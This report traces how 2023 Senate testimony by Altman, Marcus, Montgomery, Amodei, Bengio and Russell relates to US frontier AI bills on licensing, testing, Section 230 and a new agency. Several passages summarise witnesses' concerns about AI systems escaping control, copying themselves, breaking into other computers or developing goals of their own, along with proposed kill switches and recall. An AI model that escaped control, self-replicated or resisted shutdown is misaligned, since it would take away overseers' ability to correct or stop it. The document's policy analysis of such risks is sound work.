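# From hearing testimony to bill text: US frontier AI bills and the witnesses of 2023 and 2024

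## What is being traced, and what counts as a link between testimony and a bill?

In 2023 and 2024, US Senate committees asked the heads of AI companies, university researchers, security analysts and former company employees what advanced AI might do and what Congress should do about it. Senators then published outlines for AI laws and introduced bills about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Much in these outlines and bills resembles what the witnesses had asked for. For example, in May 2023 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, proposed that the government require companies to get a license to develop or release powerful models. That September, two senators who had questioned him published a plan that included licensing.

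An expert's testimony may well have led a senator to add a clause to a bill. But senators also read newspapers, meet companies in private and employ staff with their own views, and some held a position for years before any witness supported it. Working out how much the testimony influenced a bill means comparing documents and being careful about what a resemblance between them can establish.

### Hearings, frameworks and bills

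At a Senate hearing, a committee or subcommittee questions invited witnesses in public to gather information and opinions. Senators do not pass laws there. The Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law held several of the main AI hearings. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired it in 2023 and 2024, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was the ranking member, the senior senator of the minority party. Witnesses at its hearings take an oath, give a short statement and then answer questions from each senator in turn. Each senator had five minutes in March 2023 and seven in May.

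Each witness gives a spoken statement and also files a written one, usually much longer, which the committee prints at the back of the record. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the record of the hearing of 25 July 2023, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's spoken statement takes up about a page and his written one about fourteen. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told the senators that his written testimony covered three groups of risks: present ones such as bias and misinformation, the misuse of models as they get better at science and engineering, and the long-term danger of models that act autonomously. He then spent his few minutes on the second group, especially biological weapons. Searching only the spoken words would miss material that Senator Blumenthal said he had read before the session opened.

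Senators can also send witnesses written questions after a hearing, and the committee prints the answers. The committee published the official records of the July hearing and the May hearing, *Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the following year, so nobody drafting a bill in the summer of 2023 had the printed volumes. Some exchanges outside the hearing room leave no transcript at all. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), a rush version of the May hearing put online the same day, shows Blumenthal thanking Altman and Christina Montgomery of IBM for having met senators privately to help guide their work.

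A framework is a published outline of what senators want a law to do. It has no legal text or bill number, and the Senate cannot enact it. A bill has legal text and a number, and its operative clauses create duties, rights or penalties, often by inserting words into an existing statute. Some bills open with findings or a "sense of Congress", which state facts or opinions but impose no duties. A reference to a hearing would most naturally appear there. After a senator introduces a bill, it goes to a committee, which may never take it up. For the bill to become law, both chambers must pass it and, normally, the president must sign it.

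A Congress lasts two years, and bills that have not become law by its end lapse. The 118th ran from January 2023 to January 2025, and the 119th ends on 3 January 2027. A senator who wanted to revive a bill from the 118th had to reintroduce it in the 119th, where it received a new number and started from the beginning. Similar clauses in two bills with different numbers may therefore come from one office reusing its own draft, which links the bills to each other but is not evidence about testimony.

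| Date | Kind | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 8 March 2023 | Hearing | Blumenthal and Hawley's subcommittee takes evidence on legal immunity for online platforms |
| 16 May 2023 | Hearing | Altman, Montgomery and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus testify on rules for AI |
| 14 June 2023 | Bill | Hawley and Blumenthal introduce the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, S. 1993 |
| 25 July 2023 | Hearing | Amodei, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell testify on principles for regulation |
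| September 2023 | Framework | Blumenthal and Hawley publish their outline for an AI law |
| April 2024 | Framework | Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, and senators of both parties publish theirs |
| September 2024 | Hearing | Former AI company insiders testify before Blumenthal and Hawley's subcommittee |
| December 2024 | Bill | Romney's group introduces the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, S. 5616 ("the 2024 Romney bill") |
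| January 2025 | End of the 118th Congress | Its unfinished bills lapse |
| September 2025 | Bill | Hawley and Blumenthal introduce the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, S. 2938 ("the 2025 Hawley–Blumenthal bill") |
| 2026 | Bills | Senators put forward further AI bills in the 119th Congress |

### Four grades of link

The best evidence that testimony reached a bill is an explicit citation of the hearing in the bill itself, as in the 2024 Romney bill. A citation shows that the drafters knew of the hearing and thought it helped their case, but they might have written the same duties without the hearing, especially if the citation is in the bill's findings.

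Sponsor attribution, in which a bill's sponsor says publicly that testimony prompted it, is a step weaker. Sponsors know best why they acted, so their statements are some evidence of a link. But they also have reasons to credit experts, since doing so makes a bill look well founded and, when the sponsor is chairing a hearing, is polite to the panel.

A textual match is wording, or a number, so distinctive that two authors would be unlikely to choose it independently. It is good evidence that two documents are related but weak evidence of how, because the drafters may have copied the witness, the witness may have seen a draft, or both may have copied something else. Ordinary phrases like "guardrails" do not count. Senators or witnesses used that word in all three of the subcommittee's hearings between March and July 2023, so finding it in a bill would not establish a link to testimony.

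That leaves the thematic match, where the same general idea comes up first in testimony and later in a bill. A match shows little more than the order of events, and even the order can mislead. Blumenthal opened the May 2023 hearing, before any witness spoke, by saying that companies ought to test their AI systems, disclose known risks and let independent researchers in. He then asked Altman about independent testing labs, and Altman called it a great idea. In July, Blumenthal listed testing by objective third parties among the rules he wanted. Tracing a testing clause back to Altman's answer would therefore get the direction of influence at least partly wrong.

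### Common sources

Suppose a witness asks for safety tests in July and a bill requires them a year later. The witness may have inspired the bill, or the witness and the bill's drafters may both have drawn on the same executive order, think-tank paper or company pledge. In the second case, the bill's text would have been the same without the testimony.

The July 2023 hearing shows how hard it can be to trace a clause to one source. The week before, Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had made voluntary commitments at the White House, some of them on security testing and transparency. At the hearing, Amodei recommended a testing and auditing regime for new models, and Blumenthal said the White House's principles matched much of what members of Congress had been saying, notably at the last hearing. A testing clause in a later bill therefore has several possible sources (the senators' own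 statements, the May witnesses, the White House commitments and Amodei), and the people involved had been talking to one another for months.

Witnesses often say that their ideas come from other sources. In May Marcus cited the White House's AI Bill of Rights and UNESCO's guidelines as signs of a broad consensus, and Montgomery recommended the European Union's approach of setting different rules for different risks. A senator's staff could have found these ideas without either witness. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI is another possible source for any bill text drafted after that date.

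Dates can rule out some sources, since nobody copies a document that does not yet exist. A sponsor's earlier speeches can rule out a witness as the origin of an idea. Beyond that, unusual details help. Scholars tracing which medieval scribe copied which manuscript look for shared mistakes, because two scribes seldom make the same slip independently. Unlike a general call for "testing", a peculiar definition or an unrounded figure can help trace a bill's source in the same way.

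### What political scientists have measured

In the chapter *Advocacy, Information, and Policy Innovation* (2014), the sociologist Paul Burstein examined whether organizations that lobby Congress get what they want, a wider question than how often to expect testimony to change policy. He described the evidence as decidedly mixed, despite the conventional wisdom that they consistently do. He carefully linked advocacy to policy change, looking for a strong relationship, but found that advocacy had "virtually no impact".

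Burstein had counted publicly visible advocacy that reached print. He suspected that advocacy closer to the lawmaking process might work differently, especially where legislators had asked for it, and hearings are the clearest case. In theory, witnesses supply information that makes legislators more effective and helps them win re-election, and a hearing gives legislators the spoken statement, the written report and the chance to ask for more. His null result is a reason for caution about claims of influence in general, but it does not show that testimony is useless, because he measured a different kind of advocacy.

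Testimony can also shape an AI bill without changing policy, as when a drafter copies a witness word for word into a bill that then dies in committee. A study that counts policy changes would find no effect, while a comparison of texts would find a strong link, and both findings would be correct.

*Learning about legislative learning*, published by LegBranch, adds information about witnesses to the Policy Agendas Project's data on congressional hearings since 1946 to identify which kinds of organization Congress publicly brings into its work. It uses the environmental movement as its case and treats testifying as a way for a movement to help Congress choose policy instruments that can achieve their goals. But senators pick their witnesses, which makes influence harder to measure. Blumenthal told Altman in May 2023 that the subcommittee wanted him there because he had been constructive in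 pointing out the pitfalls of AI as well as its promise. If a chairman who favors regulation invites a witness who favors regulation, their later agreement is weak evidence that either persuaded the other.

One exception to this selection was Andrew Sullivan, president of the nonprofit Internet Society, who was on the March 2023 panel. He spent most of the session opposing what both senators wanted to do.

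### The No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act

When he opened the July hearing, Blumenthal said panelists at the past two hearings had told the senators that Section 230 should not apply to AI. He said he and Hawley had introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act "based on that feedback." This is an especially clear case of a sponsor attributing a bill to testimony, and most of his claim can be checked.

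Section 230 dates from 1996. Its central sentence, subsection (c)(1), bars anyone from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user libels a neighbor on Facebook, the neighbor can sue the user but generally not Facebook. A separate provision, (c)(2), protects services that restrict access to objectionable material. Chatbots fit this scheme badly because they can produce false accusations that no other user wrote. Marcus told the senators about a chatbot that had falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment, citing a newspaper article that did not exist.

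Blumenthal did not name the two hearings. They were probably those of 8 March and 16 May, since the March session was the subcommittee's first of that Congress and in July he referred to the May session as the last one.

The March hearing, printed as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Platform Accountability* (2023), was mainly about *Gonzalez v. Google*, a Supreme Court case on whether Section 230 protects YouTube when it recommends terrorist videos. AI got its own discussion only near the end, when Blumenthal raised it. Hany Farid, a computer scientist at Berkeley, came closest to the later bill. He said that if a platform's own AI system generates the content, "there's no immunity", because no third party made it. He was making a claim about existing law and did not ask Congress to codify it. Jennifer Bennett, an appellate lawyer, saw nothing fundamentally new in AI. She argued that liability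 should depend on whether the harm comes from what somebody else posted or from what the company itself does, and she put ChatGPT's output in the second category.

The other three witnesses said less that the senators could use in a bill. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor, did not want to separate AI harms from other harms and preferred to fix the incentives in Section 230 for everyone. She had warned earlier in the session that carving out one category of bad behavior at a time invites mistakes, and a bill for generative AI alone is close to what she advised against. Sullivan thought AI was just another piece of content and not part of the Section 230 conversation. Eric Schnapper, who had argued *Gonzalez* before the Court, only remarked that recommendation algorithms already relied on machine learning. Blumenthal closed the discussion by saying he was not sure they all agreed.

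At the May hearing, Dick Durbin, who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, reminded Altman of a podcast earlier that year in which Altman had agreed that Section 230 does not cover generative AI. Altman answered that he did not yet know exactly what the right answer was, and that a very new technology needed a new framework. When Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, pressed him, he said OpenAI was not claiming Section 230's protection and that the law was not the right framework. Montgomery replied that IBM was not a platform company and favored a standard of reasonable care. Marcus distinguished reproducing content from generating it, but said nobody knew whether Section 230 applied.

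Hawley himself proposed what the bill went on to do. He told Marcus it would be easy for Congress to say that Section 230 does not apply to generative AI. Hendrix's transcript runs speakers together in parts of this exchange, so the exact words are somewhat uncertain. But the remark fits what Hawley had been arguing for several minutes, that people harmed by AI should be able to sue.

The U.S. Senate's *To waive immunity under section 230 of the Communications Act of 1934* (2023) is a single section with no findings and no mention of any hearing, so no explicit citation links it to testimony. It adds a paragraph under which nothing in Section 230, apart from (c)(2)(A), limits a civil claim or criminal charge against an online service if the underlying conduct "involves the use or provision of generative artificial intelligence" by that service. It also defines generative AI as an AI system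 that can generate novel text, video, images, audio and other media from prompts or other data. The law firm Proskauer, in *Generative AI Providers Subject to Reduced CDA Immunity Under Proposed Legislation* (2023), read the bill as removing most of the immunity, including the protection in (c)(1).

The bill matches Farid's central point that a company should answer for what its own AI produces. It goes further than he did, because the word "involves" is loose and could cover disputes in which AI played only a minor part. The bill also leaves (c)(2)(A) unchanged. Franks, Bennett and Schnapper had all told Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, in March that Congress could change (c)(1) without discouraging platforms from removing dangerous material, as long as it was careful with (c)(2). This is a thematic match with sworn testimony, but neither sponsor credited a witness for it, and any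 drafter who knew the statute could have thought of it unaided.

The senators plainly held their view of Section 230 in general before the hearings. In March, before the first witness spoke, Blumenthal said that fifteen years earlier, as Connecticut's attorney general, he had told his staff the section should go. He also called the shield outdated for an era of algorithms and artificial intelligence. In *Blumenthal and Hawley to Hold Hearing* (2023), his office's announcement of that session, he was already demanding serious action from Congress. Hawley had filed a brief in *Gonzalez* arguing for a narrower immunity. The closest textual match is between his opening remarks in March, when he said it was time to give victims "their day in court", and his June statement on the bill, which uses the same four words.

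That June statement comes from his office's press release, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers* (2023). The release mentions the May hearing only to report that all three witnesses agreed Congress needed to act, and does not credit them with the idea about Section 230. Blumenthal made that connection six weeks later, at a July hearing with three new witnesses. Hawley spoke about the bill right after him and did not mention feedback from panelists. He presented the bill as a way to guarantee Americans access to the courts.

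The bill's timing has other possible explanations. Insurance Journal's *Bipartisan Bill Would End Section 230 Immunity for Generative AI* (2023) noted that the bill followed the defeat in May of two landmark cases at the Supreme Court. Blumenthal had guessed in March that the Court would turn to Congress, and Hawley had said that Congress should act whatever the Court did. The hearing and the bill also had a common source, or at least drew on the same conversation. Axios' *First look* (2023) reported that legal experts and lawmakers had already questioned whether the immunity would cover works created by AI. Altman's podcast remark was part of that conversation, and it reached the hearing only because Durbin brought it up.

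So "we heard from panelists" is fair for Farid and, with some stretching, for Bennett and Altman. "Based on that feedback" is much harder to support, because the wish to cut back Section 230 was years old and a sponsor had described the specific step of excluding generative AI more definitely than any witness did. The testimony plausibly made it easier to present the bill as a clarification, since the head of the best-known AI company had said under oath that he was not claiming the immunity.

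The bill went to the Commerce Committee, which had not held these hearings. In December 2023 Hawley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single objection defeats. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected, as Hawley's office recounted in *Hawley Calls Out Big Tech Greed, Defends Americans' Right to Protect Themselves*. A coalition that included the American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Americans for Prosperity had formed to oppose the bill. Akin Gump's *Industry and Civil Society Groups Unite Against Bill Undermining Section 230* (2023) summarized the coalition's letter, which warned of damage to free expression, content moderation and innovation. The bill lapsed when the 118th Congress ended.

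The idea of denying chatbots immunity under Section 230 outlived the bill. In September 2025 Blumenthal told a hearing on chatbots that the bill might not be sufficient and that he wanted testing before release, according to Akin Gump's *AI Hearings* (2025). In March 2026 Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, testified on Section 230 before the Commerce Committee and asked senators to make sure that harmful output from generative models gets no protection from liability, according to IAPP's *Section 230 at 30*. A draft AI bill from Sen. Blackburn's office would repeal Section 230 outright. A new bill that denied chatbots the immunity would now match testimony from 2023, testimony from 2026 and the failed bill, so the match alone would not show which of them its drafters had used.

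## What did witnesses ask for at the Judiciary hearings of May and July 2023?

All six witnesses at the subcommittee's two hearings on AI rules wanted Congress to regulate. Five wanted rules for powerful models themselves, regardless of how people used them, while Montgomery, of IBM, wanted rules for particular uses. Altman, Marcus, Bengio and Russell said AI needed its own agency, Montgomery said it did not, and Amodei was open to either answer as long as the government moved fast.

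Witnesses also supported some ideas that a senator put to them. In July, Blumenthal said he hoped the panel would endorse private rights of action, which let people who have been harmed sue a company themselves, and noted for the record that he saw "nodding heads." The witnesses nodded again when he suggested that AI companies should have to report serious failures, as happens in aviation. The nods show that the witnesses did not object, but they are poor evidence that Blumenthal got these ideas from the panel.

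### Licenses for models or rules for uses

In his opening statement in May, Altman said the government might consider "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for developing and releasing AI models above a threshold of capabilities. A company would need permission to build such a model as well as to release it. He did not say in that statement where the threshold should be or how to measure capability. He told the senators that his written testimony also covered safety requirements for the most powerful models, a process for developing and updating safety measures, and global coordination.

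Graham pointed out that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which also governs how companies build them. He asked Altman whether AI tools should need a license too. Altman said yes, and that OpenAI had been calling for this. He said he would be enthusiastic about an agency to oversee companies like his, and agreed that it should be able to take a license away, even if that put a company out of business. He had already told Blumenthal that companies should publish the results of their own tests before releasing a model, and that independent audits were also very important.

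In his statement and answers, Altman described an agency that would license the most capable models, safety standards those models must meet, and audits by outsiders. Two years later, Fortune (2025) summarized this as a proposal for a federal agency to license and audit models. By then, Tech Policy Press reported, Altman was urging a hands-off approach.

Altman raised licensing before any senator did. Neither Blumenthal nor Hawley mentioned it in his opening remarks, which the committee printed in full. Marcus called for an agency when Durbin questioned him, Graham then asked Altman about the idea, and Altman welcomed it. If the senators got the idea of licensing from anyone at the hearing, it was most likely Altman, but he was one of several people there who favored an agency. Senators had also met him privately, so they may have discussed either idea before the hearing.

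Marcus wanted independent scientists to examine AI systems before companies release them widely, in a safety evaluation that he compared to a clinical trial. He said the big companies' preferred plan amounted to "Trust us", and he saw little reason to trust them when so much money was at stake. The scientists would also need to know what data a company had used for training. If that data included the questions in a test, or something close to them, a good score is little evidence of how the model will handle something new. Marcus therefore supported Blumenthal's suggestion of "nutrition labels" for AI, but thought they would not work unless companies disclosed much more about what goes into the models.

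He also thought the country probably needed a Cabinet-level organization for AI. The Federal Trade Commission, the Federal Communications Commission and others could respond in some ways, but he argued that there were too many risks, and too much to keep up with, for each agency to act on its own. He wanted an international agency too, and perhaps eventually a neutral AI safety research body like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Companies might go along with global rules because training a model is expensive, and if every country set its own policy, a company might have to train around 190 of them.

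Altman supported him on this and cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent. He thought the United States could set standards that other countries would need to follow, partly because of its power over the AI companies and the limited supply of competitive chips.

Montgomery asked for "precision regulation", IBM's name for rules about deploying AI in specific uses, with no regulation of the technology itself. The strictest rules would apply to the riskiest uses, and the government would give clear guidance on which uses those were. Companies would have to tell consumers when they were dealing with an AI system and let them reach a real person. For higher-risk uses, companies would also carry out impact assessments showing how their systems performed in tests for bias and how else they might affect the public. She wanted companies to appoint a lead official for AI ethics and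 set up an ethics board, as IBM had done.

Altman's plan and Montgomery's would regulate different systems. If a company trained a model far more capable than any before it but had not yet sold it, Altman's plan would require a license, while the strict rules in Montgomery's would start only when somebody put the model to a high-risk use. A simple program that sorts job applications would be too weak to need Altman's license, but Congress might well count hiring as a high-risk use under Montgomery's plan. The two plans overlap slightly, because Montgomery conceded to Graham that some AI tools might need a license.

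### Tests that a model must pass

Amodei's main recommendation in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) was that new models should have to pass "a rigorous battery of safety tests" during development and again before release to the public or to customers. He did not ask for licenses, but the effect on a company would be similar, since it could not release a model that failed.

Dario Amodei wanted tests for misuse in areas such as biology, computer attacks and radiological materials to come first, because he thought those threats were severe and close, with the worst biological ones two to three years away. He said tests could also cover bias, misinformation, privacy, child safety and copyright, as well as whether an autonomous system could escape control. Nonprofits such as the Alignment Research Center were already trying to develop tests for that last risk.

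Amodei wanted models tested at regular checkpoints during training, not only once they were finished, so that a company could find and deal with a dangerous capability before training went too far. The companies' White House commitments already covered some testing of this type, but Amodei wrote that Congress could go further by making the tests compulsory for all models and requiring models to meet certain standards before deployment.

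He also saw a real possibility that strict standards would lead to "a substantial slowdown in AI development", because AI systems are hard to control even when a developer puts safety first. He added that a slowdown "may be a necessary outcome", though ideally companies would instead race to be the first able to deploy such systems safely. Accepting a possible slowdown was a large concession for the head of an AI company to make to a Senate committee, but he made it only in writing. At the hearing, he said that balancing risks and benefits would be difficult and did not mention a slowdown.

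Amodei's first recommendation was to secure the AI supply chain, partly so that the United States could regulate AI strictly. He argued that if adversaries could not easily get the technology, the country would have enough "breathing room" to impose rigorous standards on its own companies without losing its lead. The supply chain runs from the machines that make chips, through the chips, to trained models on a company's servers. Someone who steals a trained model gets the result without paying for the training, so Amodei wanted companies developing frontier models, including his own, to be required to meet stringent cybersecurity standards for storing them.

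Hawley liked Amodei's recommendation on supply chains and asked whether the country should limit or ban components made in China. Amodei replied that he did not know much about that issue and worried more about American technology ending up in the wrong places. When Hawley then asked what a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would do to chip supplies, Amodei agreed that the country needed to move chip production home faster. Hawley called the point about supply chains "absolutely critical" and used it to argue for decoupling from China, which Amodei had not proposed. A later clause on Chinese components could therefore use Amodei's phrase even if its content came from Hawley.

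Amodei also recommended funding the science of measuring AI risks. It is hard to discover everything bad that a model can do without releasing it broadly, but a broad release creates the danger. He told Blumenthal that if nobody could measure the risks, the regulatory apparatus would be "a rubber stamp." He suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency whose mandate is measurement and evaluation, oversee the testing with help from other agencies. He also supported the National AI Research Resource, a proposed public resource that could fund testing research independent of corporations.

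In answering questions, Amodei added some detail to his written statement. Blumenthal contrasted Anthropic's use of leading biosecurity experts with another company's reported use of graduate students, and asked whether the law should set qualifications for testers. Amodei agreed that the level of expertise had to be very high, but thought it more important that the tests could change as people learned which ones worked. He compared the situation to the early years of flying, when nobody knew much about what made planes crash. He also expected that, at least once, a model would pass its tests and then turn out to be unsafe, so he agreed with Blumenthal that there should be a way to recall or modify a model after release.

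### Licensing, registration and bans

Bengio wanted the government to examine AI more closely than it does medicines, transport or nuclear power. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he called for compulsory standards, independent audits, and criminal laws to restrict or prohibit the development and deployment of AI systems with dangerous capabilities. New international institutions would set minimum standards, national regulators would enforce them, and trade barriers would put pressure on countries that did not comply. He then listed twelve more specific measures:

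- ethics review boards in university and company labs whose work could bring rapid advances in AI;
- records of how developers built a system and analyzed its safety, covering the periods before training, before deployment and afterwards, so that auditors can check them;
- clear identification of AI-generated content;
- licenses for companies and people with access to highly capable systems, along with monitoring of those systems and of who works with them;
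- registration of advanced models above a set amount of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model;
- tracking of the size and scope of training data, to tell specialized systems from general-purpose ones;
- a rule that only license holders may have the source code and trained versions of the most competent models, with a substantial share of those holders bound to serve the public good;
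- strict requirements for highly advanced systems that may develop goals of their own, or bans on building them until there is clear evidence that they are safe;
- partly automatic screening of users' requests for signs of dangerous purposes such as terrorism;
- limits on how far highly capable systems can act in the world, for example through the internet;
- a link between each social media or email account and a person who has registered face to face with an ID;
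- monitoring and restriction of how biotechnology and drug companies share sensitive data and create new or modified organisms.

Some of the rules in this list depend on how capable a system is, while registration depends on training compute. Developers can count compute before anyone knows what the model will be able to do. Capability is closer to what people fear but, as Amodei had told the senators, it is hard to measure. Bengio wrote of "a specified amount" of compute but did not propose a figure.

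Russell also wanted licenses and registration, which he called a prerequisite for effective regulation. His written testimony, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), proposed licensing AI providers and registering hardware, software systems and possibly large training runs. He did not think this had to be a great burden, noting that a restaurant in the United States needs about ten kinds of permit to open, and that about 50,000 new restaurants open every year.

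Russell endorsed four ideas that were already before the senators. He told them that the committee had discussed third-party testing, licensing, a national agency and an international coordinating body, "all of which I support", and then made proposals of his own.

Bengio's proposed restrictions on systems that might develop their own goals could have covered many systems. He gave the example of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards and penalties. Russell explained in his statement that OpenAI was already using a form of it in the last phase of training ChatGPT. Bengio limited the restrictions to "highly advanced" systems, and a bill's drafters would have had to decide whether those included the chatbots of 2023.

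### Forbidden behavior, recall and shutdown

Russell admitted that nobody knew how to write a safety rule that would prohibit only the systems that threaten human existence. He proposed instead to define certain behaviors as unacceptable and to immediately withdraw from the market any system that showed them, possibly with a fine for the company. His examples were systems copying themselves, breaking into other computers, giving guidance on biological or chemical weapons, and defaming real people. Another rule might forbid systems from revealing secret or proprietary information from their training data. He wrote that these rules were necessary but not sufficient for safety, because a system that obeyed them all could still do harm.

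Russell told the subcommittee that no government agency could match the private money going into AI. But if a company could not sell its product again until it had shown that the behavior would never recur, he argued, it might go out of business, so it would have a strong reason to spend its own money on understanding its systems. The burden of proof would be on the provider, as it is for medicines and aircraft, and Russell wrote "so be it" of the possibility that a provider could not show its system was safe enough to sell.

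If applied strictly, the rule on defamation would have affected products already on sale. Russell cited cases of ChatGPT inventing accusations against real people, including an Australian mayor. He said developers might object that language models have no notion of truth, but he did not accept that as an excuse. His plan was therefore harsher on existing chatbots than Altman's or Amodei's, even though much of his testimony was about the distant problem of controlling machines more powerful than people.

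Russell also proposed a "termination obligation", which he called a "kill switch" in his spoken statement. Providers would have to build in a demonstrably effective way to shut down a system and all its copies, and use it under certain conditions, such as when the system began to replicate. Russell credited this to guidelines from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group. Blumenthal said at the hearing that Microsoft called a similar requirement "safety brakes", and Amodei said the idea made a lot of sense to him. A shutdown clause in a later bill could therefore have come from at least three sources, and only an unusual detail of Russell's proposal, such as its coverage of copies, could link the clause to his testimony in particular.

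In his statement, he also asked for researchers to have access to social media platforms, for more precise legal definitions of fairness, and for a ban on algorithms that can decide to kill people. In the longer run, he wanted computers to run only software that they could check was safe. At first, they might check only for a cryptographic signature from an authorized producer. Later, the software could carry its own proof of safety, which he thought would avoid the need for "cumbersome" licensing authorities. He conceded that the change would be a huge undertaking.

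### Liability, open models and public research

Witnesses discussed liability in less detail than testing. In May, Marcus agreed with Graham that people harmed by AI should be able to hold companies liable, and Altman said companies should have clear responsibility. Bengio asked for liability incentives that "bolster safety" without specifying them. Russell addressed the case of a developer who publishes a powerful model for anyone to download. He said that if a corporation sold enriched uranium in supermarkets and a customer made a bomb, a warning on the packet would not excuse the seller. He acknowledged that it was not completely clear where liability for AI should lie.

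Bengio and Amodei also discussed downloadable models. Bengio, a longtime supporter of open source, told Blumenthal that the government could act immediately by stopping further releases of very large pretrained models, since few companies could make them. He wanted the government to define a dangerous system and make sure that somebody evaluated future releases against that definition. Amodei was more permissive about small and medium-sized models, and he thought the risks from open models released so far were relatively limited. He worried that once a company releases a large model for download, it cannot monitor the model, change it or cut off a user. He asked for separate obligations for large developers that release models this way.

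All three July witnesses wanted public money for research, but they emphasized different kinds. Amodei stressed measurement, while Bengio asked for spending on safety at least equal to what the world spends on making AI more capable. Part of it would go to countermeasures against "rogue" AIs, because he did not expect regulation to stop bad actors. He told Blumenthal that the right rules might make a rogue AI a hundred times less likely, but did not explain how he arrived at that figure. Several secure laboratories in different countries, ideally run by nonprofits independent of governments, would develop the countermeasures under multilateral oversight. Spreading the work out would protect against one of the countries ceasing to be a democracy.

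Russell wanted the National Science Foundation to provide much more money for AI safety. He also wanted support for methods that give mathematical guarantees of safety. Like Marcus, he raised the possibility of an international research organization comparable to CERN, although he thought it could coordinate and fund research without a central laboratory.

Bengio went furthest on international law, asking for a worldwide treaty and a United Nations agency similar to the one for atomic energy. He said countries needed to agree on safety measures with China first of all. Amodei's supply chain recommendation was meant to keep an American lead. A country can guard its chips and still negotiate, but a senator could adopt either position without the other.

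### The disagreement over a new agency

Montgomery was the only one of the six to oppose a new agency. When Graham asked whether the US should have an agency to regulate AI, she answered, "I don't think so", and said Congress should build on existing regulators. Graham interrupted her several times and never let her finish explaining why. Her reason follows from the rest of her testimony. If the law regulates uses, the agencies that already oversee those uses are a natural choice to enforce it.

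Russell made the fullest case for a new agency. He said it would bring badly needed AI expertise into the federal government and could write rules as the technology changed, which a single act of Congress could not do. The European Union, he noted, had to add an entirely new section on large language models to its AI Act because nobody had been thinking about them when drafting began. He also argued that a single agency would make it easier for the United States to take part in global coordination. He expected AI to become a growing share of the economy, so he thought the country would have to create an agency eventually anyway.

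Bengio's written statement referred only to "domestic regulators" and did not mention a new American agency. He endorsed a single agency at the end of the hearing, when Blumenthal invited closing comments. His reasons, which overlapped with Russell's, were that nobody yet knew what rules would be necessary in a year or two and that the country needed one voice in dealing with other countries.

Amodei told Hawley that he was "very agnostic" about whether to create an agency or extend the powers of existing ones. His suggestion of NIST fits with this. His priority was getting tests in place quickly, and building a new agency takes time.

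Blumenthal had decided an agency was needed before any July witness spoke. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, he said in his opening remarks that he had concluded "we need some kind of regulatory agency", and he listed licensing for companies engaged in high-risk AI development as a potential rule. He had already read the witnesses' written statements, and Russell's, which argued for a new American agency, may have influenced him. But Marcus, Altman and Graham may have influenced him too, since they had all spoken in favor of an agency at the May hearing, which Blumenthal chaired.

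The six witnesses agreed more on disclosure. Altman, Montgomery and Russell all thought people should know when they are dealing with a machine, and Bengio wanted users to know when content came from one. Amodei said that a watermark, a hidden signal in an AI system's output, only makes it possible to detect where the output came from, so he wanted the law to require visible labels too. Marcus focused instead on openness about training data.

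| Witness | New US agency | License | Tests and checks | Other main requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Yes, with power to revoke licenses | For models above a capability threshold | Company tests and independent audits | Safety standards for the most powerful models; global standards |
| Marcus | Yes, probably at Cabinet level | Graham did not ask him | Safety evaluation with independent scientists before wide release | International agency; openness about training data |
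| Montgomery | No; build on existing regulators | Potentially, for some tools | Impact assessments for higher-risk uses | Clear guidance on high-risk uses; disclosure to consumers |
| Amodei | Open to either; suggested NIST as overseer | Did not ask for one | Tests that models must pass, during training and before release | Secure supply chain; funding for measurement |
| Bengio | Yes, a single agency | For companies and people with access to highly capable systems | Independent audits and documented safety analysis | Registration by training compute; criminal bans; treaty and UN agency; countermeasure labs |
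| Russell | Yes, with power to make rules | For providers | Proof from the provider that a system meets safety criteria | Recall for forbidden behavior; shutdown mechanism; international coordinating body |

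## What became of the licensing plan in the Blumenthal–Hawley framework?

Blumenthal and Hawley announced their framework on 8 September 2023, about six weeks after Amodei, Bengio and Russell testified. Licensing was the first of its five pillars. Blumenthal told a Connecticut news site that he hoped to have a "detailed legislative proposal" by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy (2023), a blog by the law firm Covington. The two senators did not introduce a licensing bill that year or during the rest of the 118th Congress.

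The *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), as copied in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, is about 500 words long, with one paragraph for each pillar. It cites no hearing and names no witness. Four days after the framework was announced, at the end of a hearing on it, Blumenthal said he could go down the framework and "tie the proposals to specific comments made by Sam Altman" or other witnesses, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record. He then adjourned the hearing without doing so. Some of the proposals are easy to tie to witnesses' comments, but for others the closest source is one of the senators, or a company that had not yet testified before the senators.

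### Licensing by an independent body

The first pillar would require a company to register with an independent oversight body if it developed "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. To hold a license, the company would have to maintain programs for managing risks, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting harmful incidents. The body could audit companies that applied for a license.

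The plan's provision for general-purpose models resembles Altman's proposal. Its provision for high-risk situations is closer to Montgomery's, although she wanted strict rules for risky uses and conceded only that some tools might need a license. By combining the two, the senators covered more companies than either witness had asked for.

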